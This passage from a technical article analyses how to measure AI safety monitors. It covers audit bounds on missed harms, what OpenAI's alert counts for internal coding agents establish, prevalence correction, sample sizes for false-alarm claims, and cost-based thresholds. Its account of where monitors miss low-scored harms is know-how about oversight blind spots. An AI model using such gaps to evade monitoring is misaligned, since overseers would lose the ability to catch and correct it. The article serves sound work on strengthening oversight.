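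Finding no harm in 300 runs from the lowest range still leaves an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of harm in that range, which would be almost 900 of the 90,000 runs. Sampling more of the runs with middling scores improves the estimate if the missed harms are among them, but weakens the evidence about harms that the monitor scores very low. An operator who is worried about those harms needs a larger sample from the lowest range or a way of finding incidents that doesn't depend on the monitor.

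Investigators' mistakes also become important when harm is rare. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless runs harmful, an audit of 1,000 harmless runs will produce about ten false discoveries. Each one in the lowest range would add 300 runs to the estimate. Every apparent miss with a large weight should therefore get a second, independent review.

### What OpenAI's alert counts can establish

In March 2026, OpenAI published alert counts from a monitor of its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, over five months the monitor had covered tens of millions of agent trajectories (records of what an agent did during a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because of deliberate testing by staff. None triggered an alert of the highest severity.

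These counts put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor gave a moderate alert to at most one trajectory in 20,000. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at that level would have been at most about 0.005%. There were also few enough alerts, about 200 a month, for people to review them.

The published counts do not determine the monitor's precision, its hit rate or the frequency of misbehavior. If one in 10,000 of the 20 million trajectories contained moderate misbehavior, there were 2,000 cases, and the monitor missed at least half of them because it raised only 1,000 alerts. If the frequency was one in a million, there were only 20 cases, and at least 980 of the alerts were false alarms or staff tests.

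A lack of alerts at the highest severity is also hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's hit rate. If the monitor detects each case at that severity independently with probability h, the chance that it misses all N cases is (1 − h)^N. With a hit rate of 90%, the monitor would be unlikely to miss every case if there were two or more. With a hit rate of 10%, there could be as many as 28 cases and still at least a 5% chance of no alert.

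OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is evidence about the hit rate, because the employees did not rely on the monitor to find those cases. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases they reported. The 95% lower limit on the hit rate is 74% if they reported ten cases and 95% if they reported 59. Both limits apply only to the kind of misbehavior that employees notice, which may also be easier for the monitor to detect.

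A random audit of unflagged trajectories would help supply the missing numbers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks on the monitoring system, along with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Audit results are most informative when they include the sampling method, the number of cases checked and the number found harmful.

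### Estimating prevalence from the share of flagged cases

An operator who knows a monitor's error rates can estimate the prevalence of harm without investigating individual cases. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Lee and colleagues' correction for language-model graders is the same formula. It works reasonably well when most of the accepted answers really are correct.

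When harm is rarer than false alarms, most of the flagged share is error. With the example monitor and a prevalence of 0.1%, the expected flagged share is 1.09%, of which 1.00 percentage points are false alarms. The estimate depends on the small remainder, so a minor mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate can overwhelm it. Suppose the operator assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the true rate differs slightly:

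| True false-alarm rate | Flagged share | Estimated prevalence | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.89% | −0.12% | 0.10% |
| 1.0% | 1.09% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1.2% | 1.29% | 0.32% | 0.10% |

A test on 1,000 harmless cases cannot distinguish these false-alarm rates, because its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. More traffic doesn't help, since it only makes the flagged share more precise. Replacing a negative estimate with zero would hide the problem by making it look as if the operator had found no harm. Errors in the hit rate matter much less. If the hit rate were 80% instead of 90%, the middle estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

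At this base rate, checking random cases directly is more efficient than using the correction. Suppose the operator wants a standard error equal to a quarter of the true prevalence. The correction would need about 200,000 known harmless cases to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. A direct count would need about 16,000 random cases, enough to find about 16 harmful ones. An audit weighted by score could need fewer still.

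### How many harmless cases a low false-alarm rate needs

A claim that the false-alarm rate is at most 1% also requires a minimum number of harmless cases. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no false alarm in m independent cases would be at most 0.99^m. This falls below 5% at m = 299. In general, for a target rate α and confidence 1 − δ,

m = ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) derives this minimum for systems that inspect manufactured parts. The result does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, so it applies to risk monitors too. At 95% confidence, a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs 2,995 harmless cases, and a target of 0.001% would need about 300,000.

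These numbers apply only if the test produces no false alarms. With one false alarm, a tester needs 473 cases to support the 1% claim, and with two, 628. A tester can also set the threshold from the data by flagging only scores above the highest score among 299 harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 1%.

The guarantee assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future harmless cases, so 300 actions from three agent runs would not be enough.

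A monitor with a stable AUROC still needs to be tested at a particular threshold. One inspection system that Deng tested had an average AUROC of 0.974. Across three splits of the data, its AUROC varied by only about 0.006, but the share of defects it detected at the chosen threshold ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

### Setting the alert threshold from costs

Low precision may be acceptable if reviews are cheap and missed harm is expensive. Suppose that each review costs one unit, that a missed harmful case costs L units, and that a review always prevents the harm. Reviewing a case with probability p of harm saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile when

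p > 1/L

If a missed case costs as much as 500 reviews, the operator should flag every case with a probability of harm above 0.2%. This must be the probability at the base rate in use. For the example monitor, these are the expected costs for 100,000 cases:

| Rule | Cost at 1 in 1,000 | Cost at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 50,000 | 500 |
| Flag scores of 0.99 | 6,440 | 960 |
| Flag scores of 0.90 and above | 6,090 | 1,050 |
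| Flag everything | 100,000 | 100,000 |

When one case in 1,000 is harmful, flagging cases at both high scores reduces the cost by almost 90%, even though 92% of the flagged cases are harmless. When one in 100,000 is harmful, any flagging costs more than it saves. The probability of harm at a score of 0.99 is then just under 0.1%, so reviewing flagged cases would be worthwhile only if a missed case cost more than about 1,010 times as much as a review.

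The threshold can also be written as a likelihood ratio. For a probability threshold t, the operator should flag a case when

likelihood ratio > t/(1 − t) × (1 − π)/π

With t = 0.002, the required likelihood ratio is 2 when one case in 1,000 is harmful and 200 when one in 100,000 is. If scores are calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, these ratios correspond to scores of 0.67 and 0.995. LLaDA-Guard's default threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. When one case in 1,000 is harmful, that threshold is right only if missing a harmful case is 1,000 times as bad as a review.

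When reviewers' time is limited, an operator may have to flag fewer cases than the cost rule recommends. The best choice is then to review the cases with the highest probability of harm until the time runs out. This works only if the monitor has enough distinct scores. Of the 100,000 cases in the one-in-1,000 example, 988 share the top score, so a team that can review only 500 can't use the scores to choose among them.

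The choice between monitors also depends on how bad a missed fabrication is compared with an extra review. Kim and colleagues recommend a checker with a low false-alarm rate when reviewers are scarce, and one with a high hit rate when a missed fabrication would do serious harm. They give DeepSeek-V3.2 as an example of the second kind. But among 1,000 references with a 2% base rate, it would catch only about 0.1 more faulty references than Claude Opus 4.7 while raising 537 more false alarms, which is more than 5,000 extra reviews for each additional faulty reference caught. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.7 requires only about 13 extra reviews for each additional faulty reference caught, so it would be worthwhile whenever missing a fabrication is worse than doing those reviews.
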